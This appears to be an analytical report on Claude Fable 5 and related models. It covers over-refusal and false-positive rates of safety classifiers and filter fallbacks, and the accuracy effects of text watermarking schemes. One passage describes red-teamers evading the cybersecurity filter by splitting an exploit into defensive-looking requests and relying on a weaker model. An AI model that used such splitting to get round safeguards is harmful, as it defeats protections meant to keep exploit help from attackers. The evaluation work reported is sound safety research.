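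A second stage can also reduce false positives, because the two classifiers tend to make different mistakes. If the probe flags a harmless question about swimming-pool chlorine, the stronger classifier may well clear it. But an attack that the probe misses never reaches the stronger classifier. To keep the protection, the developer has to make the probe sensitive enough to flag nearly every attack, which sends more harmless requests to the second stage.

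Those requests take longer and cost more to process, and some users probably send more of them than others. If half of a toxicologist's exchanges reached the second stage, the overhead on her work would be 10% at the illustrative price. She would pay for it only if the provider charged her separately, but she might notice the delay.

### Why the first system has two refusal rates

Sharma and colleagues report that the first system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give its refusal rate as 0.073%, but their figure comes from a rebuilt version with the same basic design and different rules and thresholds. Both teams set thresholds using WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

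| | Original version | Rebuilt version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| False positives allowed on WildChat | 0.5 points extra in longer conversations, 5% on single requests | 0.1% |
| Where Anthropic measured refusals | 5,000 sampled conversations | First week of deployment |
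| Result | 0.38 points extra | 0.073% |

The thresholds are the most likely explanation for the drop in refusals. The rebuilt version covered more subjects, which would normally increase refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to rules covering more than chemical weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. But the rebuilt version refused only a fifth as much as the original after Anthropic set a far tighter limit on false positives.

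The January system's 0.05% rate is, as Anthropic says, an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but it is about a third lower than the rebuilt version's rate. Neither paper tests the original and rebuilt versions on the same attacks, so nobody can say how much of the 87% came from better classifiers and how much from more lenient thresholds.

### What a low average leaves unknown

The 0.05% figure covers every exchange that the system marked for refusal. Anthropic calls these harmless queries, but the research paper reports the figure as a flag rate, and some of the flagged requests may have been real attacks. Therefore, at most 0.05% of all traffic was wrongly refused, but the rate among chemists could be much higher.

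The first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of the harder ones in GPQA. In 1,000 everyday conversations about chemistry, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the average increase in refusals. Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result mainly to the classifier's limited understanding of difficult chemistry. In their tests, larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, so at least some of these mistakes are avoidable.

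There are no comparable figures for the January system. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues mention that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, but they don't say how much more often, or how many of those requests the second stage cleared. Broader rules could raise a field's refusal rate further, as with the biology classifier on Claude Fable 5.

Google DeepMind does report results for ordinary and specialist requests separately. The table shows the probe Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments and two general models they prompted to act as classifiers.

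| Classifier | Ordinary coding requests flagged | Harmless security requests flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% |

The probe and Flash missed the same share of short attacks. Flash wrongly flagged fewer ordinary requests, but a security engineer would see about half as many false positives with the probe. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 150 security requests and 60 conversations, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Flash missed fewer of the attacks spread over several messages (13.5% against 26.3%), so the probe's lower rate of false positives for the engineer may partly reflect weaker protection.

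Wrongful blocks are more clearly avoidable in medicine. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), two open classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma. A hospital that switched from Llama Guard to ShieldGemma would therefore remove about four-fifths of the wrongful blocks with little change in protection, at least on these questions.

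Specialist tests can exaggerate the loss too, if they count refusals that the classifier did not cause. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested 100 harmless prompts on a model with either a separate classifier or a probe added, and each system failed to answer 26% of them. The model alone refused 8%, so the classifier or probe accounted for about 18 percentage points.

A rate per exchange also understates the effect on long tasks. An AI agent that debugs a program or analyses a dataset may go through hundreds of exchanges, and one refusal can stop the task. If each exchange had a 0.05% chance of refusal, independent of the others, a task of 200 exchanges would have a 9.5% chance of at least one refusal. Real refusals probably cluster in certain tasks, so most long tasks would run without interruption, while a few would fail repeatedly.

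## A broad filter deployed and then narrowed: biology on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately used a filter that sent almost every biology request to a weaker model, whether or not the request was dangerous. In August it narrowed the filter and reported that about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model. Everyday health and school questions now get through far more often, but professional research still does not. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how much harmful content the narrower filter misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from weaker protection.

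### The June launch

Anthropic's classifiers on earlier models had blocked only a narrow range of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it blocked a wider range on Fable 5 because well-resourced groups might want the model's help with highly risky research, and because the model could now do more real scientific work. In one test, it did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use that kind of virus to carry genes into cells, but the same predictive skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

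Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, to show why it is hard to separate legitimate requests from dangerous ones. To develop the drug, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist asking for help with that step would have been asking how to isolate a toxin, and a classifier would have had little evidence beyond the chemist's word that the purpose was to make a medicine.

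Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a more precise filter, which it says would have taken weeks or months. Instead, it released the model for other uses first, knowing this would frustrate biologists. The choice is easier to defend because a delay would not have helped them. They would have gone on using Claude Opus 4.8, the model that now answered their flagged requests. People whose work was only partly biological had a better complaint, since a long task could trigger the filter halfway through.

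At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting all users and all the new classifiers, including those for cybersecurity. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks in a set of ten general tests, mostly on science questions. Both averages are consistent with the refusal rate of nearly 100% that Vals AI found on biology questions, because most requests were about something else.

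### What the filter caught in July

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was suspended soon after launch, following US export controls prompted by a jailbreak technique. The model returned on 1 July with a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, then tested Fable 5 on 6,845 questions from eight medical benchmarks. They sent each question once through Anthropic's API, compared the answers with a fixed key, and recorded refusals separately. The table gives Fable 5's score on the questions it answered and Opus 4.8's score on the whole test.

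| Benchmark | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, answered questions | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | too few answers | 27.4% |
| PathVQA (images of diseased tissue) | 171 | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| PubMedQA (findings of research papers) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing exams) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
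| MedXpertQA, text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| MedXpertQA, images | 400 | 8.0% | 80.2% | 62.3% |
| SLAKE (radiology) | 250 | 0% | 49.2% | 47.0% |
| VQA-RAD (radiology) | 179 | 0% | 45.8% | 41.9% |

GPT-5, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of the text benchmarks. Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats all three on the questions it answers. This is probably true of the specialist exams, where its lead is large. On MedQA it led GPT-5 by only 0.6 points, and GPT-5's score also covers the questions that Fable 5 refused.

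The refused questions were not especially hard or obviously dangerous. In RareBench, a model has to list the ten most likely diagnoses for a patient's symptoms, and many of the refused cases involved inherited metabolic disorders such as phenylketonuria, which hospitals in many countries test newborns for. On MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from Step 1, the basic science part of the licensing exam, compared with 45.1% of the answered ones. This implies that the filter refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of questions from the later, more clinical parts. A medical student revising physiology would therefore have been refused about ten times as often as one revising treatments.

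Rewording the questions helped very little. The original RareBench prompt described the model as a decision-support system assisting a specialist. When the researchers removed that description and resubmitted the 1,115 refused cases, the service still refused 1,011. Some of the 104 changed outcomes could be due to chance, since nobody resubmitted the original wording for comparison.

The subject of the case seemed to matter more. The service refused 99.7% of cases from a collection dominated by metabolic disorders, but only 48.8% from another in which the answered cases were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. These rates exactly match the run with the reworded prompt. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute them to the original prompt, but that can't be right, because the service refused all but seven cases in that run. The difference between the two collections is large, but it applies only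 to cases the service had already refused once.

### What a fallback changes

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is far better for the user than a refusal. Okonkwo and colleagues received 1,945 refusals, all under Fable 5's name, and saw no sign of an answer from Opus 4.8, which they took as a conflict with Anthropic's description of the service. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* probably explains the discrepancy. Switching is automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but customers who use the programming interface get a refusal unless they have set up switching themselves.

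The MedQA results allow a rough estimate of what they would have gained. Fable 5 answered 1,015 of the 1,273 questions correctly, or 79.7%. Opus 4.8 correctly answered at least 179 of the 222 questions that Fable 5 refused, judging by how the models' mistakes overlapped. Passing the refused questions to Opus 4.8 would have raised the score to at least 93.8%, slightly below what Fable 5 might have achieved without the filter.

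As on Agents' Last Exam, a fallback probably lowers quality more on harder work. Fable 5 scored 18 points higher than Opus 4.8 on MedXpertQA's image questions, although the two models weren't tested on quite the same questions. A specialist with a difficult scan would lose much more from a fallback than a student with a textbook question, and would have no easy way to tell which answers were worse because of it.

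Fallbacks also affect how broad a filter should be, because they change both sides of the rule for setting a classifier's threshold. A legitimate user loses less, because they still get an answer. Blocking also averts less harm, because an attacker gets that answer too, and the filter prevents only the additional harm that the stronger model could do. For most medical questions, both the loss and the harm averted are close to zero. When Fable 5 could help an attacker and Opus could not, a fallback keeps almost all of the protection of a refusal, and an innocent user loses less. A fallback therefore justifies a broader filter, and a developer that adds a fallback may reasonably end up with more false positives than before.

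After a switch, the app notifies the user and labels the new answer, but it stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation. Someone who switches back may trigger the filter again, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memories, so a paragraph on a web page can cause a switch even if the user never typed anything about biology. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before trying again, but that does little to help when the trigger was in a document.

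The service also cut off some answers partway through. Of the 305 refusals on MedXpertQA's text questions, 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning before the cutoff. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* reports that the filter blocked users' harmless requests and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. The filter had become a running joke, and one observer complained that Fable 5 wouldn't explain how babies are made.

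### The August rewrite

Anthropic narrowed the filter by repeating the process it had used to build its earlier classifiers. Over several weeks, it rewrote the constitution, describing the harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised constitution, retrained the classifier and checked that harmful and dual-use research requests would still generally trigger it. The new version took effect on Anthropic's own products on 6 August.

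Anthropic expected users to see far fewer fallbacks when they asked about symptoms, lab results or school biology. It also expected doctors to get more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic didn't consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development. The filter also kept a safety margin around the restricted subjects.

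The weaker model that handled biology fallbacks also improved, from Opus 4.8 in June to the newer Opus 5 by August. A researcher who saw no drop in fallbacks therefore probably still got better answers, a gain that a count of fallbacks does not include.

Anthropic has described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it reported an 85% reduction in biology-related fallbacks across its products. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its September announcement of the next version, says the safeguards fire 85% less often "for benign requests related to elementary biology and medical questions". The first figure covers all biology fallbacks, while the second may cover only those involving elementary questions. If 80 of every 100 biology fallbacks had involved elementary questions and 20 had involved research, an 85% reduction in the first group alone would leave 12 + 20 = 32 fallbacks, an overall reduction of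 68%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the fallbacks had involved elementary questions, or if research fallbacks fell by a similar percentage.

Under either description, the total number of fallbacks on Fable 5 should have fallen by less than 85%, because the August update did not change the cybersecurity filter. The percentage also doesn't measure how often a particular user still meets the filter. An 85% reduction would leave a nurse with 6% of her questions diverted if the rate before August was 40%, and 1.5% if it was 10%.

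### What happened to protection

Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful content, but that doesn't quantify how often it does. The rate can't be inferred from the reduction in fallbacks, because attackers make up so little of the traffic. If there were 10,000 biology fallbacks, 20 of them from people planning harm, an 85% reduction would leave 1,500 fallbacks and let 8,500 requests reach Fable 5. The reduction would be the same whether those 8,500 included none of the dangerous requests or all 20.

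Measuring the change in protection would require testing the June and August classifiers on the same harmful requests, including disguised ones. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, and they have more disguises to try when a filter makes more exceptions for ordinary work.

The August update narrowed what the filter was supposed to block, and Anthropic says it also made the classifier better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones. In June, Anthropic had meant to block almost all biology, so most of the wrongful blocks came from the rule and not from the classifier's mistakes in applying it. A narrower rule could have reduced them without a better classifier. The 85% figure combines the effects of both changes.

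Much of the reduction probably did not weaken protection. Opus 4.8 had already been answering the diverted questions, and it did well on the kind Okonkwo and colleagues tested, so sending a question about kidney function to Fable 5 gives an attacker nothing new. This reasoning is weaker for requests close to virology or toxicology, where Fable 5 might add something dangerous. Those are also the requests where a small change in the filter's boundary matters most to researchers.

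Okonkwo and colleagues' questions would make a good before-and-after test of access. Rerunning the 1,945 refused questions on the August classifier would show whether access had improved as much for rare-disease diagnosis, for example, as for school biology. Comparing the classifiers at matched strength would still need Anthropic, or a tester it trusts, to supply the harmful requests.

### Cybersecurity in September

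Anthropic revised its cybersecurity filter when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Zeeb reported a 60% reduction in false positives. Elsewhere in its announcement, Anthropic describes this reduction differently, saying that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. That figure would also include any correct blocks that had disappeared.

Part of the reduction came from a rule change. Anthropic now lets anyone use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which was blocked on Fable 5. Anthropic still blocks using the model to write exploits for those vulnerabilities, test a network by attacking it or search for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. It reasons that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

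Suppose 40 of every 100 interventions had been for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Allowing that work would remove all 40, so a 60% overall reduction would require removing only 20 of the other 60. A developer who never looks for vulnerabilities would then see about a third fewer interventions, not 60% fewer. Anthropic gives no such breakdown, so the real proportions could be very different.

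Separate evidence suggests that the filter also became more precise. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations with older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those about fixing known vulnerabilities or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1's filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, though still more than Opus 5's. The old rules were also meant to allow this kind of work, so the drop reflects better accuracy and not just looser rules.

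Anthropic also published much more about protection than it had for biology in August:

- The classifiers caught essentially every example in its set of harmful requests.
- An automated attacker, allowed up to 400 attempts per task, had about as much difficulty with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the model without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

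These results make a large loss of protection unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a small one, since a filter may catch everything in a test because the test is easy. In four sessions, Trajectory Labs' testers got around the rules and obtained an exploit by splitting the work into requests that looked defensive or educational and relying on a weaker model for the critical steps.

The new permission seems to have helped attackers little. On Anthropic's test of finding and exploiting flaws in open-source software, the model behind Fable 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which was already available to the public and allowed the same work. When writing exploits, the same model gained full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with only 4 for Opus 5. Anthropic therefore allowed vulnerability searches, where Fable 5.1 had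 no clear advantage, and kept blocking exploit writing, where it did. The permission also helped defenders less than it might seem, since they could already have used Opus 5 for the same search.

The interventions had been losing Anthropic some goodwill. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*).

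### What applies to Fable 5.2

Fable 5.2, released in November, still has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In most apps, flagged biology requests go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Researchers and security teams can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 instead.

Opus 4.8 has been the fallback for cybersecurity through three versions of Fable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which have the same weights as Fable 5.1 and 5.2, scored 78.3% and 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known vulnerabilities. As Fable improves, a security engineer loses more each time the filter wrongly sends her request to Opus 4.8, even if that happens no more often. Anthropic could reduce that loss by choosing a newer, more capable fallback, but that model would also give more help to attackers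 whom the filter correctly flags.

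## Watermarks in generated text

A text watermark is a hidden pattern that a secret key leaves in a model's choice of words. It can harm users by making the model write the wrong dose or the wrong name for a drug. Some watermarks make wrong words more likely, while others, which seem to include Claude's, leave the odds of every word unchanged on average. Researchers have found extra factual errors and flawed medical reasoning in watermarked text, but most of the damage came from settings that change the odds, which the deployed systems probably don't use. Schemes that should cause no damage also caused some, though less, and this still needs an explanation.

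### Three ways to mark text

Before choosing each token, the software combines the secret key with the last few tokens of the text and uses the result to give every possible next token a score. The scores look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them. The software then uses the scores to help choose the token. A detector later checks whether a passage contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

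Suppose a model is about to write a dose. It gives the right number a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, so without a watermark it writes the wrong number 10% of the time.

The green-list scheme, or KGW, marks about half of all tokens as green and makes them more likely. As Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, describe it, each token's new probability is proportional to

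p × e^(δg),

where p is the model's own probability, g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for the rest, and δ sets the strength. With δ = 2, being green multiplies a token's weight by about 7.4. If only the wrong number is green, its weight rises to 0.74 against 0.9 for the right one, and its chance rises from 10% to 45%. If only the right number is green, the chance of a mistake falls to 1.5%. It stays at 10% if both are green or neither is. The four cases are equally likely, so the average is 16.6%. Good luck can't make up for bad luck here, because the chance of a mistake had only 10 points to lose.

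Keyed Gumbel sampling gives each token a number R between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the correct token has p = 0.9 and R = 0.5, it scores 0.5^(1/0.9), or about 0.46. A wrong token with p = 0.1 and R = 0.8 scores only 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so the correct token is picked. The wrong token would need a very high R to win, such as 0.95, which gives about 0.60.

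*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the proof that choosing the token with the largest R^(1/p) preserves the model's odds. The quantity −ln(R)/p behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p, and the token with the shortest wait has the largest R^(1/p). If one event happens at rate 0.9 and another at rate 0.1, the less frequent one happens first 10% of the time. Any one key fixes the choice for a given context, but averaged over keys, the model still writes the wrong number 10% of the time.

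SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, developed at Google DeepMind, holds a tournament:

1. Draw pairs of tokens at random, using the model's probabilities.
2. Use the key to mark every possible token 0 or 1. In each pair, a 1 beats a 0, and chance settles a tie.
3. Pair the winners with each other, using fresh marks, and continue for typically 20 to 30 layers.
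4. Write the final winner.

In practice, the software calculates the resulting probabilities without drawing all the tokens. If only the wrong number has a 1, it wins a match whenever it appears in the pair, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If only the right number has a 1, the wrong number wins only when it fills both places, which has a probability of 0.1², or 1%. The average of 19% and 1% is 10%, the wrong number's original probability, so the two effects cancel out exactly.

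Larger matches make the watermark easier to detect because they are more likely to include a token marked 1. But they also break the balance, as the table shows for a single layer.

| Chance of writing the wrong number | Green list, δ = 2 | Tournament, two per match | Tournament, five per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key favours only the wrong number | 45% | 19% | 41% |
| Key favours only the right number | 1.5% | 1% | about 0% |
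| Key treats both alike | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Average | 16.6% | 10% | 15.2% |

The average chance of a mistake stays at 10% with two-token matches, however many layers there are, but passes 20% with 30 layers of five-token matches. "SynthID" can therefore refer to a watermark that leaves the chance of a mistake unchanged or to one that more than doubles it.

### The distortion-free guarantee

A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over secret keys, it leaves the probability of each output unchanged. When this holds for whole answers, the watermark can't lower expected accuracy. Let p(y) be the model's ordinary probability of giving answer y, and let c(y) be 1 if y is correct and 0 if not. Then

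average accuracy over keys = Σ c(y) × (average over keys of the probability of y) = Σ c(y) × p(y),

which is the accuracy without a watermark. The same argument applies to anything a judge can assess from a single answer, including invented drug names and faulty reasoning. A test that finds a loss on average over many fresh keys has therefore found a scheme, or an implementation of one, that isn't distortion-free.

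Keyed Gumbel sampling and two-token tournaments guarantee this for each token but not necessarily for a whole answer, because the key produces the same scores whenever the same few tokens recur. Suppose an answer lists the dose for five patients, and the same words come before each number. Without a watermark, the model gets all five right 59% of the time and almost never gets all five wrong. With keyed Gumbel sampling, it gets all five right 90% of the time and all five wrong 10% of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same in both cases. Repetition can also trap a model in a loop, where a repeated phrase leads to the same next word and so to the same phrase again.

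The guarantee also covers only one answer at a time. Under keyed Gumbel sampling with a single key, a user who asks for another answer to the same prompt gets the same text again, so asking several times doesn't show how sure the model is. TextSeal, a watermark from Meta, reduces this problem by switching at random between two keys. SynthID also keeps some ordinary randomness in its choices.

### The case that users lose nothing

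In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it would watermark Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act and the code of practice it had signed in July. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the method is a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of the randomness used to pick words and has no practical effect on quality. Anthropic says its own tests found no change in content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures.

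In a live trial at Google DeepMind, Dathathri and colleagues compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses with and without a watermark, and found no statistically significant difference. Human raters who compared answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

A trial of that size is good evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark. It is weaker evidence that the watermark leaves factual accuracy unchanged, because someone who asks for a drug dose usually can't tell when the answer is wrong. A small rise in medical or legal errors could also be undetectable in an average over all of Gemini's traffic.

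Anthropic points out that factual text and code offer few word choices for the watermark to use, because often only one word is right. This is true when the model gives one word nearly all the probability. In the dose example, the model's top choice has a probability of only 90%, so the watermark still helps determine which word is chosen, and the user depends on the scheme to keep the probabilities the same.

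Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's claim on Claude itself. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that carry the watermark, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2, and says it applies worldwide, including to text from cloud partners. Testers can't turn the watermark off, so they can't compare answers with and without it to measure a small loss. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the sampling settings, but those changes would also affect the answers and confound the comparison.

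Sander and colleagues published much more detailed results for TextSeal. At a temperature of 0.6, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 70.6% on 12 benchmarks both with and without the watermark. At 1.0, it averaged 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without. The clearest loss was on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where the score fell by 3.7 points at both temperatures. Every program that failed only with the watermark was missing the same line, which imports a standard component.

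They then repeated five of the benchmarks with five secret keys and compared the results with five unwatermarked runs. The table gives average scores in percent, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Benchmark | No watermark | TextSeal | TextSeal, skipping repeated contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 41.0 ± 1.2 | 40.6 ± 1.2 | 40.8 ± 0.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.9 ± 0.3 | 95.6 ± 0.3 | 95.9 ± 0.3 |
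| HumanEval (programming) | 97.1 ± 0.9 | 97.6 ± 2.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7 |
| MBPP (programming) | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 49.8 ± 0.4 | 49.7 ± 0.6 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 87.1 ± 1.6 | 87.8 ± 0.6 |

The loss on HumanEval disappears in the average over keys, as the guarantee predicts. But scores vary much more between keys than between ordinary runs, so a provider that uses one key could happen to pick one that lowers performance. The missing import line may be an example. Many programs begin similarly, so a key that leads the model to skip the line once will tend to do so again.

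In a separate test, people compared 6,000 pairs of answers in five languages. They preferred the watermarked answer in 643 cases and the ordinary one in 620, and had no clear preference in the rest. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.4 percentage points, so any effect of the watermark on how people judge short explanations is small.

When writing these answers, the model used 16% more reasoning tokens with the watermark than without it (an average of 240 instead of 207), a difference the raters could not see. Sander and colleagues attribute the increase to chance, but it appeared in all five languages. Repetitive reasoning is another plausible cause, because they used a single key and did not skip repeated contexts. Users who pay for reasoning tokens would have paid for the increase.

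### The case that watermarks add errors

Rieff and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, tested five watermarking schemes on medical exam questions and examined the reasoning as well as the final choice. Where possible, they set each scheme to the weakest strength at which a detector caught at least 99% of watermarked answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. They used an AI judge to look for mistakes in the reasoning. A physician who checked 650 outputs mostly agreed with the judge's findings on invented terms, but agreed less often on real terms used wrongly.

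Exam scores mostly held steady. For Phi-4-14B with SynthID, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, but the share of answers that were correct despite flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Invented medical terms rose from 0.3 to 6.9 per 100 questions. Watermarked models in the study wrote "plutonium channels" instead of "potassium channels" and "pentaprazole" instead of the drug name "pantoprazole". A patient might not question the invented drug name, though a doctor would probably notice the plutonium error.

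Watermarking affected larger general-purpose models less. With SynthID at an even stronger setting, the rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers rose only from 8.1% to 9.3% for Llama-3.1-70B. It rose from 12.9% to 27.5% for a medical model of the same size, so size alone did not prevent the effect.

In *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (October 2026) reported that all six watermarking schemes in their main test caused a net loss of correct answers. They gave models 1,000 questions, each with a short passage containing the answer, then took the number of answers that went from right to wrong with the watermark and subtracted the number that went from wrong to right. In one example, a patient's lowest glucose reading changed from 78 to about 73. In another, the court case *Doe v. Smith* became *Doe v. Smithson*, in a sentence that read well.

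The table gives the net loss for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, when the detector caught 90% of watermarked answers. The last two columns show the loss after two remedies.

| Scheme | Net loss of correct answers | Sparing factual tokens | Also restoring attention to the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWEET | 15.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| KGW (green list) | 12.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| GumbelSoft | 8.3 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
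| DiPmark | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-Max (keyed Gumbel) | 3.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The order makes sense because the green-list methods change token probabilities most directly. But DiPmark, Gumbel-Max and SynthID all have distortion-free versions, which should not reduce text quality on average.

Ye and colleagues argue that a watermark can cause mistakes even if it preserves the odds. They say that once the watermark has led a model to write "session" instead of "meeting", the model may pay less attention to the passage and then get the date wrong. They did find that attention to the relevant facts fell as the watermark grew stronger. Their explanation works for schemes that change the odds, but it can't explain an average loss in a scheme that is distortion-free for whole answers. An unwatermarked model also writes "session" some of the time and then runs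 the same risk, so a watermark that doesn't make "session" more common doesn't make the later mistake more common either.

### Why the results conflict

The conditions of the three studies differ in ways that matter for the guarantee.

| Study | SynthID or Gumbel variant | Secret keys | Repeated contexts | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rieff and colleagues | SynthID with five tokens per match for the Phi-4 result | One fixed | No skipping described | 0.7 |
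| Ye and colleagues | SynthID-style and Gumbel-Max at several strengths, method of strengthening not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 0.7 |
| Sander and colleagues | TextSeal, distortion-free for each token | Five on five benchmarks | Tested with and without skipping | 0.6 and 1.0 |

The variant of SynthID that Rieff and colleagues used explains most of their medical result. They also tested weaker versions on Phi-4-14B and reported how often a correct answer contained a confidently stated error.

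| Tokens per match | Watermarked answers detected | Exam accuracy | Correct answers with a confident error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 81.5% | about 12% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 81.2% | about 14% |
| 3 | 84.5% | 80.8% | about 14% |
| 4 | 97.2% | 80.0% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 79.3% | 25.0% |

The distortion-free setting, which uses two tokens per match, nearly eliminates the damage. It changed exam scores by an average of +0.2 points across the six models in the main accuracy comparison. But with this setting the detector missed more than half of Phi-4's watermarked answers, so Rieff and colleagues used a stronger one. They consider 99% detection the level that regulation would require. If regulators did require it for answers of a few hundred words, providers might have to choose a setting that adds errors.

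The rise to 26.3% therefore probably doesn't apply to Claude or Gemini. Sander and colleagues describe Gemini's watermark as distortion-free, and Anthropic's description of Claude's watermark fits the two-token version. Anthropic hasn't published the number of tokens per match or said whether it skips repeated contexts. Either detail would make its claim easier to assess.

Watermark strength may also explain many of the losses that Ye and colleagues found. With the SynthID-style watermark on Llama, the net loss rose from 0.5 points at 50% detection to 2.7 at 90% and 4.8 at 98%. Adding layers to a two-token tournament would make the watermark easier to detect without lowering expected accuracy. Adding tokens to each match, or tilting keyed Gumbel sampling towards high values of R, would make the watermark easier to detect but would also lower expected accuracy. The rise in losses therefore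 suggests that the stronger settings were no longer distortion-free.

TextSeal's result is harder to explain this way, because its adjustable setting controls how often it switches keys and doesn't change the odds. When Ye and colleagues tested it, 7.7% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.8% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.9 points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.8). Unbiased Watermark, another method designed to preserve the odds, had a net loss of 3.6 points. Its published interval of 3.1 to 3.9 is much too narrow, because 71 answers in 1,000 went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, which implies an interval of roughly 1.6 to 5.6. Both net losses are still larger than chance differences between questions would normally produce.

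The keys could be responsible. The software combines the key with the preceding tokens, so even a single key gives different passages effectively fresh scores. But answers to similar questions often start with the same words, and a single key then pushes all of them the same way. An interval based on differences between questions doesn't account for this shared effect of chance. Repetition within a single answer is a less likely cause for TextSeal, because it normally looks at the last three tokens and Ye and colleagues blocked the models from repeating any run of three. A mistake in the implementation is also possible.

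Rieff and colleagues' results for DiPmark, the one scheme they tested only in its distortion-free form, also look partly like a shared chance effect. With one key, the rate of flawed reasoning behind correct answers rose in all seven models that took the text-only exam, including a significant rise from 11.4% to 15.0% for Phi-4. Among seven models that answered questions about medical images, the rate rose in three and fell in four.

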